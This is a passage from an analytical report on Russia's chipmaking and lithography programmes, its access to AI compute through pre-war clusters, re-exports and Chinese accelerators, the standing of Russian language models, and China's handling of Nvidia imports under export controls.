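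Domestic training is China's main way to avoid that. Chan thinks moving to Chinese chips could make the country's AI industry less vulnerable over time, and that companies that have already adapted will have a head start. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should become clear that year whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through long training runs. The clearest evidence that they can would be a frontier-sized model that a Chinese laboratory had pre-trained entirely on Ascend chips, with published details of the hardware and its utilisation.

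## Russia's chip factories and lithography programme

Chinese laboratories can fall back on domestic AI chips, while Russia makes none. Its most advanced factories make chips at 90 nm, a generation that the leading chipmakers reached around 2003. The government is paying for new factories and Russian lithography machines, but its plans are mostly for chips used in cars, bank cards, industry and weapons.

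### From Soviet machines to TSMC

The Soviet Union built its own lithography machines, and its last serious projects were at Planar, a company in Minsk, Belarus. That work stopped in 1991, at the 350 nm level. Техносфера. Россия, a Russian site that campaigns for domestic industry, blames the long gap that followed on officials who believed Russia could buy everything abroad. When money for chipmaking returned in the late 2000s, Russian factories bought foreign machines for 130 and 90 nm chips but did not move on to smaller sizes.

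The Russian processor designers MCST and Baikal Electronics needed finer processes, so TSMC made their Elbrus and Baikal chips until it cut them off in 2022. Engineers lay out a chip for one particular process, so moving it to another factory means redoing much of the design. At 90 nm the chip would also be far larger and slower.

MCST now hopes for new factories in Russia. Its deputy director, Konstantin Trushkin, expects the first 28 nm production lines to start between 2028 and 2030, according to Notebookcheck. 3dtested's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030* quotes an argument that Elbrus would be the natural product for these lines because nobody would license Intel's x86 instruction set to a Russian manufacturer. Baikal is in a weaker position because its main processors use Arm cores and British sanctions have cut it off from Arm.

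### What the factories make now

Russia's two established contract chipmakers, Mikron and Angstrem, both offer processes from 250 to 90 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia develops its first chipmaking tool*. More than 60% of the chipmaking tools at Element, the group that owns Mikron, date from before 2000, and 43% of those (about a quarter of all the group's tools) date from before 1990, according to CNews' *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (2026).

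The third manufacturer, NM-Tech, is rebuilding the plant of the bankrupt company Angstrem-T in Zelenograd, a town near Moscow where much of the Russian chip industry is based. Some of the tools came second-hand from the American chipmaker AMD. NM-Tech says it has mastered its 250 and 130 nm processes and is still developing its 90 nm process. It plans to reach full capacity in 2028. An earlier government plan put that capacity at 15,000 wafers a month. The wafers are 200 mm across, the size the leading chipmakers used before they moved to 300 mm.

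Konstantin Lapotko of the holding company SNDGLOBAL told CNews that Russian factories process about 8,000 200 mm wafers a month, while Russian customers need about 30,000 at 90 nm and above. That output has the same silicon area as about 3,600 wafers of 300 mm, or about 7% of the monthly capacity that SMIC added in 2025. Even if NM-Tech reaches its target and the other factories maintain their output, Russia will fall short of Lapotko's estimate of demand.

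All this production relies on foreign supplies. These include silicon wafers, photoresist, gases, high-purity chemicals, and spare parts and servicing for imported machines, according to an industry expert quoted by CNews. Lapotko estimates that Russia has 25 to 40 foreign lithography machines of the 130 nm class. Russian chipmakers have also imported obsolete ASML machines from China, according to Dutch media reports cited in heise's *Chip production*.

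Russia may be preparing another chip factory in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, where it also builds long-range attack drones. In June 2026 the zone advertised for a lead engineer to set up a chip production line with lithography machines from ASML, etching tools from Lam Research and ion implanters from Applied Materials. One CNews source said the machines had already arrived. The advertisement is good evidence that Alabuga is preparing such a line, but it does not show which node the line will use or how many wafers it could process.

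Old equipment and small volumes make Russian chips expensive. A 200 mm wafer costs about $4,000 on average, roughly four times as much as in China, according to *Российская Объединенная микроэлектронная корпорация может заработать 2,6 трлн рублей на чипах* (2026). The state will therefore probably remain one of the main buyers.

### The 350 nm machine

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre (ZNTC) and Planar have revived the lithography work that stopped in 1991. Their 350 nm machine finished its tests in December 2024, according to TrendForce, and Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* later reported that it had cleared official inspections. Intel made Pentium II processors at 350 nm in 1997. The machine uses a solid-state laser, which gives more power for less electricity than the usual mercury lamp, and exposes an area of 22 by 22 mm at a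 time.

ZNTC was due to deliver the first production lithography machine in December 2026, for 392 million roubles (about $4.8 million), according to CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа. Поставка до конца 2026 года* (2026). The buyer is Mapper, a Moscow factory that belongs to the state defence group Rostec and makes silicon sensors. The machine can process 63 wafers an hour at a diameter of 150 mm, or 43 at 200 mm.

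Mapper can make up to 5,000 wafers a year, each only 100 mm across. Even at ten exposures per wafer, the machine could do a year's work in about five weeks, so its use there will provide little evidence of how well it performs in volume production. The second machine is for a company in the Element group, where it may get a better test.

### The 130 nm prototype

ZNTC's next machine is designed to make 130 nm chips. The ministry of industry ordered it in December 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The programme costs 5.6 to 5.7 billion roubles (about $70 million). The machine uses the same 193 nm light as SMIC's ASML machines but lacks their water immersion, high-quality lenses and precise stages.

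The main prototype stage was due in March 2026, but the ministry accepted it on 7 August and demanded a penalty of 139 million roubles for the delay. The programme was meant to replace foreign machines but still depended on foreign parts. ZNTC's head, Anatoly Kovalev, blamed European sanctions, which had caused problems with foreign suppliers, according to *Создателя российского литографа на 130 нм оштрафовали на 139 млн рублей* (2026).

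According to the accounts for that stage, Planar received about 450 million roubles for the machine, its mechanical units, and parts and adjustment, and the firm Lassard received 500 million for two prototype lasers. Materials and components cost another 913 million. ZNTC's own share of the work includes the overall design, the lens calculations and the manufacturing process.

The machine was not yet ready for a factory when the stage was accepted. Kovalev told CNews in August that preliminary tests and the basic manufacturing process were still to come. ZNTC planned to adjust the laser at NM-Tech and the lithography machine at its own site. The company hopes to begin deliveries in 2027, but Shilov considers volume production unlikely before 2029.

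ZNTC has promised a speed of 100 to 140 wafers an hour, at least twice that of the 350 nm model, but nobody has yet shown that the prototype can reach it. Shilov puts the price at about $7.3 million a machine. Lapotko estimates that Russian factories will need 15 to 25 such machines by the early 2030s. If ZNTC sold 25, the development cost would be almost $3 million per machine. A market that small gives private companies little reason to invest and engineers few machines to learn from.

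### Electron beams, photomasks and the 90 nm machine

ZNTC has also built an electron-beam machine for 150 nm features. Like the Chinese one in Hangzhou, it is too slow for mass production, but it lets designers change a chip without paying for new masks. Two prototypes were being tested in mid-2026. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported that a June tender sought to have one moved 2,000 km from Zelenograd to an undisclosed location.

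The same technique can make masks for ordinary lithography machines, and Russia needs those too. Planar is developing tools to draw, inspect and repair masks for 90 to 65 nm chips, and most of the tools were due in 2026, according to *Чипы без ASML* (Dexter, 2026). Zelenograd is also getting a mask centre that is meant to advance in stages to 28 nm.

Deputy industry minister Vasily Shpak announced in March 2026 that work on a 90 nm lithography machine would begin that year. CNews' *В 2026 году Россия начнет работать над следующим поколением литографа* (2026) estimates that the work could take about four years, until about 2030. ZNTC had not decided whether to bid. An independent expert said factories could print 90 nm chips on the 130 nm machine by exposing each dense layer twice, though this would be slower.

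Optics are the harder problem. A Russian chipmaker told CNews that nobody in the country could process the quartz needed for the lenses. In 2025 the ministry cancelled a tender to produce calcium fluoride crystals, which are used in the lasers' optics. Техносфера. Россия, however, predicts a Russian 90 nm machine around 2028, partly because the route is already known. As in China, knowing the route helps most with prototypes, but Russia has far fewer engineers and suppliers than China to turn a prototype into a reliable product.

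### Roadmaps and what came of them

In 2023 the ministry aimed for Russia to make 28 nm chips by 2027 and 14 nm chips by 2030, but neither date is realistic any more.

| Goal | Earlier target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm lithography machine | 2026 | Prototype accepted, deliveries promised from 2027 |
| Lithography machine for 7 nm chips | Trial version in 2026, final version in 2028 | The 130 nm prototype is the country's most advanced |
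| 28 nm chips | 2027 | No working factory, about 2031 at best |
| 14 nm chips | 2030 | Factory due by 2036 |

An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences promised a lithography machine for 7 nm chips, Tom's Hardware reported. A newer roadmap sets out a machine for 40 nm chips by 2028, one for 28 nm by 2032 and one for below 10 nm by 2036. The 40 nm machine would process just over five wafers an hour, according to SemiMedia, too few for a commercial factory.

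NM-Tech is building a second plant in Zelenograd for 28 nm chips on 300 mm wafers. *Застряли в начале 2000-х* (2026), relaying a Chinese report, says the launch of an unnamed chip factory has slipped from 2026 to the end of 2027. Element's plan for a factory like NM-Tech's allows three years between the first test wafers and volume production at 28 nm. If the delayed factory is NM-Tech's new plant and it takes as long to reach volume production after launch, it would do so around the end of 2030, close to the 2031 date that Notebookcheck gives for the first Russian 28 nm chips.

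Russian chip plans can get far ahead of their funding, as Element's Volga project shows. It has a 41-hectare site in Tatarstan, a list of machines and four possible Chinese technology suppliers. The factory would start with 55 to 40 nm chips and reach 28 nm in its fifth year, at a cost of 750 billion roubles (about $9 billion). But the director said in May that he had found no funding, and the company had three employees, according to CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (2026). Element now says it will reconsider the project.

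Russia's chip design software also lags. Russian designers still use programs from Synopsys and Cadence, although both companies stopped supporting Russian users after 2022. CNews' *В России создадут САПР для проектирования чипов 28 нм* (2026) reports that the ministry did not plan to order the second stage of a Russian 28 nm design tool until the end of 2026, and that the 90 nm version was still unfinished in July.

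### The new state corporation

The government is merging Element, NM-Tech and Angstrem into a United Microelectronics Corporation. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, sent the government a strategy for the new company in September 2026. The strategy calls for 1.1 trillion roubles (about $13 billion) of investment by 2036, of which Sberbank would pay about a fifth and the state the rest, according to CNews. That total is about a quarter of the size of the third phase of China's main chip fund.

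The strategy includes a new factory for chips down to 14 nm. *В России появится завод по производству 14-нанометровых процессоров* (2026) reports that planning and process development would run from 2027 to 2029 and construction would finish by 2036. An industry source put the cost of such a factory at about $10 billion. The budget for 2030 to 2036, when most of the building would presumably take place, is much smaller:

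101 + 69 + 262 = 432 billion roubles, or about $5 billion

That is half the estimated cost of the factory, and the money must also support the corporation's other plants. Most of the people CNews spoke to doubted that a planned levy on electronics would raise the full amount or that the state, which is running a deficit, could make up the difference. Money also won't help if nobody will sell Russia the machines, and the experts quoted consider access to equipment the main obstacle.

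The three companies together earn about 43 billion roubles a year (about $520 million), and their finances are weak. NM-Tech had revenue of 649 million roubles in 2024, but its loan from the state development bank VEB.RF, due at the end of 2027, can reach 116 billion. Mikron has pledged property and equipment against loans of 11.6 billion roubles, most of which refinanced older debt, according to CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026).

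Sberbank's forecasts depend on the state paying high prices. In its best case, NM-Tech could charge defence customers up to 1.98 million roubles (about $24,000) for a 300 mm wafer, according to CNews' *Россия заработает 2,56 триллиона на своих чипах* (2026). That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for a TSMC wafer at 3 nm, a process several generations ahead of anything NM-Tech plans.

### What old chips can do

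Chips made on 90 or 130 nm processes are good enough for many products. Factories around the world still make them for bank cards, passports, SIM cards, sensors, car electronics and the microcontrollers that run industrial machines. Power chips gain little from smaller transistors because they handle high voltages and currents, and the 350 nm machine is suitable for making some of them.

Many weapons have similar needs. A missile's guidance system or a drone's flight controller does far less calculation than a phone, and Russia makes so few missiles that the price of each chip hardly matters. The state also has strong reasons to prefer a domestic supplier. Under Sberbank's strategy, the new corporation would have 80% of the Russian market for "special" products, the usual term for military ones, but only 15% of the market for chips in transport, industry and city infrastructure.

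It is much less clear how many Russian-made chips already go into weapons. According to 24 Канал, chips from the electron-beam machine will probably go into missiles, but this is a guess based on the machine's low output. Investigators who have taken apart missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine have found large numbers of foreign chips, many of them ordinary American processors and memory. Russia evidently still imports many of the chips its weapons need, including types its own factories could in principle make. One planned exception is infrared detectors for drones and thermal sights. Mapper is part of a project to produce about 11,500 of them a year by 2028.

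AI chips are out of reach because a 90 nm process fits so few transistors into a given area. Intel's Prescott, a Pentium 4 processor of 2004, and Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that TSMC has made at 7 nm since 2020, allow a comparison between finished products:

90 nm (Prescott): 125 million transistors ÷ 112 mm² ≈ 1.1 million per mm²

7 nm (A100): 54,200 million transistors ÷ 826 mm² ≈ 66 million per mm²

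Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, is about 59 times as dense as Intel's 90 nm Prescott. At Prescott's density, the A100's circuits would cover about 48,600 square millimetres, more than the area of one and a half 200 mm wafers, the size Russian factories use. A designer would have to split the circuits among at least 57 dies of the largest printable size, and moving data between the dies would take extra time and energy. Transistors in 90 nm chips also run at higher voltages and drive longer wires, so the same calculation would take many times as much electricity.

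Volume cannot make up for this. Suppose that all 8,000 wafers a month were 90 nm ones and that every transistor on them worked:

8,000 × 12 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 62,000 A100s a year

Each A100 has about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed, so the total would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Russia would have to stop making all other chips to reach even that total, and it has no high-bandwidth memory for the processors.

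The government does not plan to make AI chips at home. Shpak said in September 2026 that Russia's level of investment would not let it compete across the whole of electronics and that it should focus on specialised segments. The ministry's goals for 2036, as CNews reported them, correspond closely to the three meanings of self-sufficiency:

| Type of chip | Military products | Industrial products | Consumer products |
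|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, GPUs and memory | Not among the types listed | Russian design, foreign factories | Russian design, foreign factories |
| Industrial, power and microwave chips | Russian factories, machines and materials | Russian factories, foreign machines and materials | Russian design, foreign factories |

MCST's hopes for Elbrus are therefore more ambitious than the ministry's plan, under which foreign factories would still make processors for industry in 2036. The plan does not specify which factories would accept the orders. TSMC will not accept them, and the Chinese foundries that could make advanced processors are already short of capacity for Chinese customers.

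## How Russian AI developers obtain computing power

Since no Russian factory can make AI chips, Russian developers depend on foreign ones. They bought some before the 2022 sanctions, have since imported others through third countries, and use some computing capacity in China. Two companies, Sber and Yandex, train the country's largest models.

### Sber, Yandex and the dispute over Qwen

Sber, as Sberbank now calls itself, develops the GigaChat models. On 26 November 2026 it released GigaChat 4, which accepts up to a million tokens of text and has an open licence that allows commercial use, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). A few days earlier, Vedomosti had called it the largest Russian language model and reported expert estimates that it cost 4 to 6 billion roubles (about $50 to 75 million) to develop.

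In September 2026 Yandex, the search company that makes the Alice AI assistant, published the weights of Alice AI Foundation, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters. Yandex said it had trained the model from scratch, responding to Sber's chief executive, German Gref, who had said in July that only Sber had a fully Russian model and that Yandex merely adapted Alibaba's Qwen models. Yandex denied this, according to Vedomosti.

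Gref was probably right about Yandex's earlier models. Rambler's *Как устроены российские конкуренты ChatGPT* (2025) described YandexGPT as built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with most of the original parameters reworked and a large amount of Russian text added. *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (2026) reports that Yandex's technical report on the new model also describes a move from further training an existing model to full pre-training. T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS also have models, called Gen-T and Cotype.

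A Russian law in force since 1 September 2026 defines a "sovereign" AI model as one built entirely from domestic components, including code, architecture and infrastructure, while a "national" model may use foreign components. If "infrastructure" includes chips, no large Russian model could qualify as sovereign. The government has not yet issued the rules for granting either status.

Yandex's design keeps training cheap. Only 3 billion of the model's 80 billion parameters are active for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to run it backwards, and the main stage of training used 17.5 trillion tokens:

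6 × 3 billion × 17.5 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

If each H100 ran at 35% of its peak 16-bit speed, 1,000 of them would finish in about 11 days. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, Sber's previous flagship, has 28 billion active parameters and would need about nine times as much calculation for the same text. A source at a cloud provider told Vedomosti that the main stage of Yandex's training cost 150 to 450 million roubles ($2 to 5 million). Another expert estimated the cost at about 4 billion roubles on rented Nvidia systems, which looks high for the main run alone.

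### Chips from before and after the sanctions

Epoch AI's table of known computing clusters lists the machines that Yandex and Sber built before the invasion of Ukraine. All of them use Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100:

| Cluster | Owner | A100 chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 | about 350 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 | about 340 |
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | at least 800 | at least 250 |
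| Christofari Neo | SberCloud | 792 | about 250 |

The Chervonenkis figure is the number of chips Yandex used to train one model there for 65 days. Epoch AI notes that Sber sold SberCloud, the owner of Christofari Neo, in March 2022, so it is unclear how much of that machine Sber still uses. Yandex has been moving its clusters to new sites after drone attacks, and CNews reports that the company says the attacks did not damage the clusters.

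These clusters add up to only about 1,200 H100-equivalents, but the list covered 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025, and Epoch AI has since stopped updating it. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation*, the list includes systems built after 2024 only if they equal at least 1,000 H100s, so it would miss smaller Russian purchases.

Yandex and Sber almost certainly have newer chips. Yandex trains its models in FP8, which made training 30% faster, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сэкономит 4,8 млрд рублей за счет оптимизации обучения нейросетей* (2026). Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes a model trained in FP8 at every stage. Neither Nvidia's A100 nor Huawei's 910C has hardware for FP8. The first Nvidia data-centre GPU to support it was the H100, which went on sale after the American embargo on Russia began. The companies must therefore have imported restricted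 chips or used chips in another country.

Smaller customers can also rent advanced chips. Russian companies that rent GPU servers typically use two to eight cards, including H100s and H200s, according to Kommersant's *ИИ разгоняет ускорители* (2026). Their average monthly bill rose by 64% in a year to 2.3 million roubles (about $28,000). ServerNews' *Спрос на GPU-инфраструктуру в России за год взлетел в шесть раз* reports that entry-level cards are easy to find, but the powerful ones needed to train large models are scarce.

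### Re-exports and computing abroad

The best-documented re-export route ran through India. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade records, that the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences had sent 1,111 Dell servers worth about $300 million to Russia between April and August of that year. Each server of that model can hold eight H100s or similar AMD chips. If all of them were full:

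1,111 servers × 8 chips ≈ 8,900 chips

That is seven times the computing power of the four pre-war clusters, and one exporter shipped it in five months. Trade records show what a company declared, but not which chips were inside the servers or who finally used them.

Russian companies can also use computers abroad. The state bank VTB runs an AI centre in China and is building a cluster for training models, because hardware is difficult to test and buy in Russia, according to RB.RU's *Греф заявил о планах Сбера перейти на китайские чипы для GigaChat*. The centre uses Chinese chips, so American limits on renting out American chips do not obviously affect it. There is no good public estimate of how much foreign computing power Russian companies rent.

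### Russia's total compute

The Russian IT group T1 published the most direct estimate in March 2026. It counted the equivalent of more than 10,000 A100s in commercial data centres and about 8,000 in companies' own facilities, CNews reports. By Epoch AI's ratio, an A100 equals about 0.32 of an H100:

18,000 × 0.32 ≈ 5,700 H100-equivalents

T1's estimate is probably too low, since the Indian shipments alone may have contained more. T1 relied on spending statistics and public data, and companies that import embargoed chips have good reason not to disclose them.

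Spending suggests a higher figure. T1 puts the Russian market for AI accelerators at 52 billion roubles in 2024 and 63 billion in 2025, or about $1.4 billion in total. If all of it had bought eight-GPU servers of the H100 class at $400,000 each:

$1.4 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 ≈ 28,000 H100-equivalents

The real number is probably lower, because much of the money goes to small cards. In CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026), one server maker estimates the 2025 market at only 30 to 40 billion roubles. But each Blackwell chip in the mix would add several H100-equivalents.

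A reasonable range for Russia at the end of 2025 is therefore 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.05 to 0.15% of the world's total and 0.6 to 1.7% of China's. Russia's share is probably falling. T1's figures imply that Russian spending grew by 21% in 2025, while world sales of compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

Yandex has responded by using its chips more fully. At night, when fewer people use its services, it moves idle GPUs to training. According to CNews, Yandex says this and other measures saved 9.2 billion roubles (about $110 million) in the first half of 2026.

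### Chinese accelerators

Russian companies have been slow to adopt Chinese chips, the obvious replacement for Nvidia's. Sber and T-Bank began testing them in September 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026), and VTB followed in April 2026. During a visit to China in May, Gref said that Sber was not yet using Chinese processors for GigaChat but hoped to adopt them gradually.

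None of these reports names the supplier or gives a quantity, so they do not show that Huawei has sold Ascend chips to Russia in bulk. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* describes the Ascend 950 as the most likely candidate, but notes that Sber would have to wait behind Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which has ordered $5.6 billion of the 950PR alone.

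China's chip shortage makes it harder for Russia to buy Chinese chips, but Russia's needs are small. Adding 15,000 H100-equivalents, which might double Russia's stock, would take about 30,000 Ascend 950s, or 3% of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Chinese government could arrange a sale of that size, but it would leave fewer chips for Chinese laboratories, and Chinese banks would risk American sanctions if they handled the payment.

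Software is another obstacle. T1's deputy head, Kirill Bulgakov, says that moving to a new supplier's chips in effect requires rewriting a model's code, which he calls an almost prohibitive barrier for large customers. Sber and Yandex have engineers who could do this work, but most Russian companies do not.

### Russian AI chip designs

Russian companies have designed AI chips, but only small ones for running trained models. NTC Module, a Moscow firm, designed the NM6408, a processor for tasks such as image recognition. It performs about 0.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second, compared with 67 trillion for an H100. The chip is designed for a 28 nm process, so a foreign foundry has to manufacture it.

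No Russian chip competes in data centres. Yadro, Aquarius and about ten other companies assemble AI servers in Russia, all with foreign GPUs, according to an executive at the software company Astra. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in state systems and critical infrastructure because there were no Russian ones, CNews reports. Sber bought 41.9% of the chipmaker Element in January 2026, but Element mainly makes chips for defence and industry.

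### How good the Russian models are

Sber tested GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, released in July 2026, against its own previous model and DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025:

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
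| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 49.3 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Average of 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra nearly matched a Chinese model that was seven months old, though it was far behind on command-line tasks. American models were further ahead. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI used different software to run the test and let the model reason before answering, which GigaChat 3.5 Ultra does not do.

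In Sber's chat comparisons, by contrast, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra beat GPT-5 in 63 to 71% of cases, and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well. Such comparisons favor pleasant answers in good Russian, so they are a weaker measure of a model's ability to do difficult work.

GigaChat 4 has closed some of the gap. Business News This Week's *Sber unveils GigaChat 4, model capable of operating autonomously* reports Sber's claim that the model matches DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long series of steps by itself. Sber also reports that it scored higher than GLM-5.3 in programming and had the best results in Russian conversation of any model tested. Sber compared GigaChat 4 only with open-weight models and left out Moonshot's Kimi, the strongest Chinese model family.

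Yandex's model scored 50.5 on a programming test, level with a Qwen model less than half its size and well above the 38.1 scored by the base version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. But Yandex's pre-training included a stage of reasoning and agentic data, which may give its model an advantage over base models trained without such a stage.

Gref estimated in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. He blamed limited computing power and said developers who can run many experiments in parallel are now winning. Gref has an interest in asking for more investment, but Sber's own comparison with DeepSeek suggests a similar lag. Since Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, the best Russian models are probably at least a year behind the frontier.

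### What open weights make possible

Open-weight models let a country use a better model than it could train itself. Anyone can run one on their own machines and train it further on their own data. The original developer has already paid for the pre-training and the failed experiments, and cannot switch off downloaded copies.

Running such a model takes modest hardware. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model with room left for users' conversation data. Smaller models need much less. For example, Sber's GigaChat 4 37B runs on one or two graphics cards.

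Russian businesses are quickly adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap and can run on domestic infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Rambler warns that adapting a model trained mostly on foreign text may carry over foreign accounts of events and lead to mistakes in specialised fields. Russia also depends on which models Chinese companies choose to publish, and Alibaba no longer publishes all of its models.

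Developers who use open-weight models still need chips to serve users. T1 estimates that only 9% of Russian organisations have all the computing power they need for AI. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, argues that how a country uses a model matters more than improving the model further. Even if he is right, a shortage of inference chips would hold Russia back.

### Military uses and the frontier

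Military uses need less computing power than a public chatbot, since a few servers could translate intercepted messages, search documents or help programmers write malicious code. An adapted Chinese model would be useful for all of these, and chip sanctions can do little to prevent such use. If Kimi K3's test results are typical, the adapted model would still be weaker than the best American models, especially at hacking.

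The clearest public evidence of AI in Russian weapons involves systems much smaller than frontier models. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U attack drone could find and choose targets by itself, using a computer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module for robots. These modules are cheap and widely sold, so they are harder to control than data-centre GPUs. Russia's ability to use AI on the battlefield therefore depends more on access to ordinary electronics than on its ability to train large models.

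Russia's entire stock of AI chips may be no larger than the cluster used to train a single frontier model. Several companies share that stock, and they also need it to serve users. The government plans to spend 70 billion roubles (about $850 million) on AI by 2030. If it spent all of that on servers, it could buy roughly 17,000 H100-class chips at the server price used above. DeepSeek's planned Huawei installation in Inner Mongolia would supply nearly five times as much computing power as those chips.

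## Whether export controls slow self-sufficiency or speed it up

China has found substitutes for foreign suppliers at most steps of the chip supply chain, while Russia, under broader controls, has not. Critics think the controls caused much of China's progress by giving its companies a protected market. Supporters think China would have built these industries anyway and that the controls have delayed its progress.

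### Chinese industrial policy before and after the controls

China published "Made in China 2025", a plan to modernise its manufacturing, seven years before the United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools. The plan's 2015 roadmap called for Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. China missed the first target. Aishengna began making immersion machines only in 2026, and factories are still testing them.

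The state invests mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, raised $52 billion, and the third, in 2024, raised about $48 billion. The committee also cites an estimate of $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. More than half of the Big Fund's money therefore predates the controls of October 2022, although the 2019 round came the year the United States blacklisted Huawei. In January 2026 CNews reported that officials were preparing another package of up to 500 billion yuan (about $72 billion).

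Early funding did little to make Chinese factories buy Chinese tools. In 2020, six years after the first round, domestic toolmakers had only 6% of their home market. A former employee of the toolmaker Naura told Reuters that factories like SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". The former employee said that changed when the 2023 restrictions left the factories no choice.

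The Chinese state now adds its own pressure by requiring that half the equipment in new chipmaking capacity be Chinese. Officials have not published the rule, but three people described it to Reuters. A company that wants approval to build or expand a factory must show in its procurement tenders that it will meet the quota. Officials eventually want factories to use only domestic equipment. The rule leads factories to choose Chinese tools even where they could legally buy foreign ones.

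### Beijing's limits on Nvidia

China's government has also kept out American chips that the United States was willing to sell. From about August 2025 it effectively blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. In January 2026, the same week that Washington formally approved H200 exports, Chinese officials told technology companies not to buy the chips unless necessary and told customs agents not to let them in. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* reports that Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s.

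Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers without depriving Chinese AI laboratories of chips. Officials considered requiring every buyer of H200s to also buy a set proportion of domestic chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). The two governments' conditions also conflicted. American regulators required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told companies to reserve Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, Tom's Hardware reported.

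Beijing partly relented in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others could apply to buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of those to stay outside the mainland, according to Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*.

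By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Their combined arithmetic speed is about two thirds of what Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China and has not explained why.

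### Market share and sales

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. By October 2025 he put it at zero (TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*). But the research firm IDC found a share of 55% for all of 2025 (Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor*) and 34% for the first half of 2026.

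Huang was probably describing legal sales of Nvidia's data-centre chips, while IDC may have counted smuggled ones too. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it included. Customers headquartered in China still brought in $7.9 billion, about 8% of Nvidia's revenue, in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That figure can include chips those companies run abroad.

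Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, give IDC's 2026 shipments and growth rates, from which the 2025 figures follow:

| AI chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | more than 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All suppliers | about 1.9 million | 2.0 million |

Chinese chipmakers roughly replaced the Nvidia chips that no longer arrived, but IDC's total chip count grew by only about 5%, while the world's sales of AI compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. The comparison is rough because IDC counts chips regardless of speed. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to grow much faster, by 83% in 2026.

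These figures also show why a rising domestic share is weak evidence about the controls:

domestic share = domestic chips ÷ (domestic chips + imported chips)

A ban raises Chinese companies' share of the domestic chip market by cutting imports, even if they make no more chips than before. Huawei has made real progress, nearly doubling its shipments. But many of its chips contain Korean memory, and some contain TSMC dies, so shipments overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

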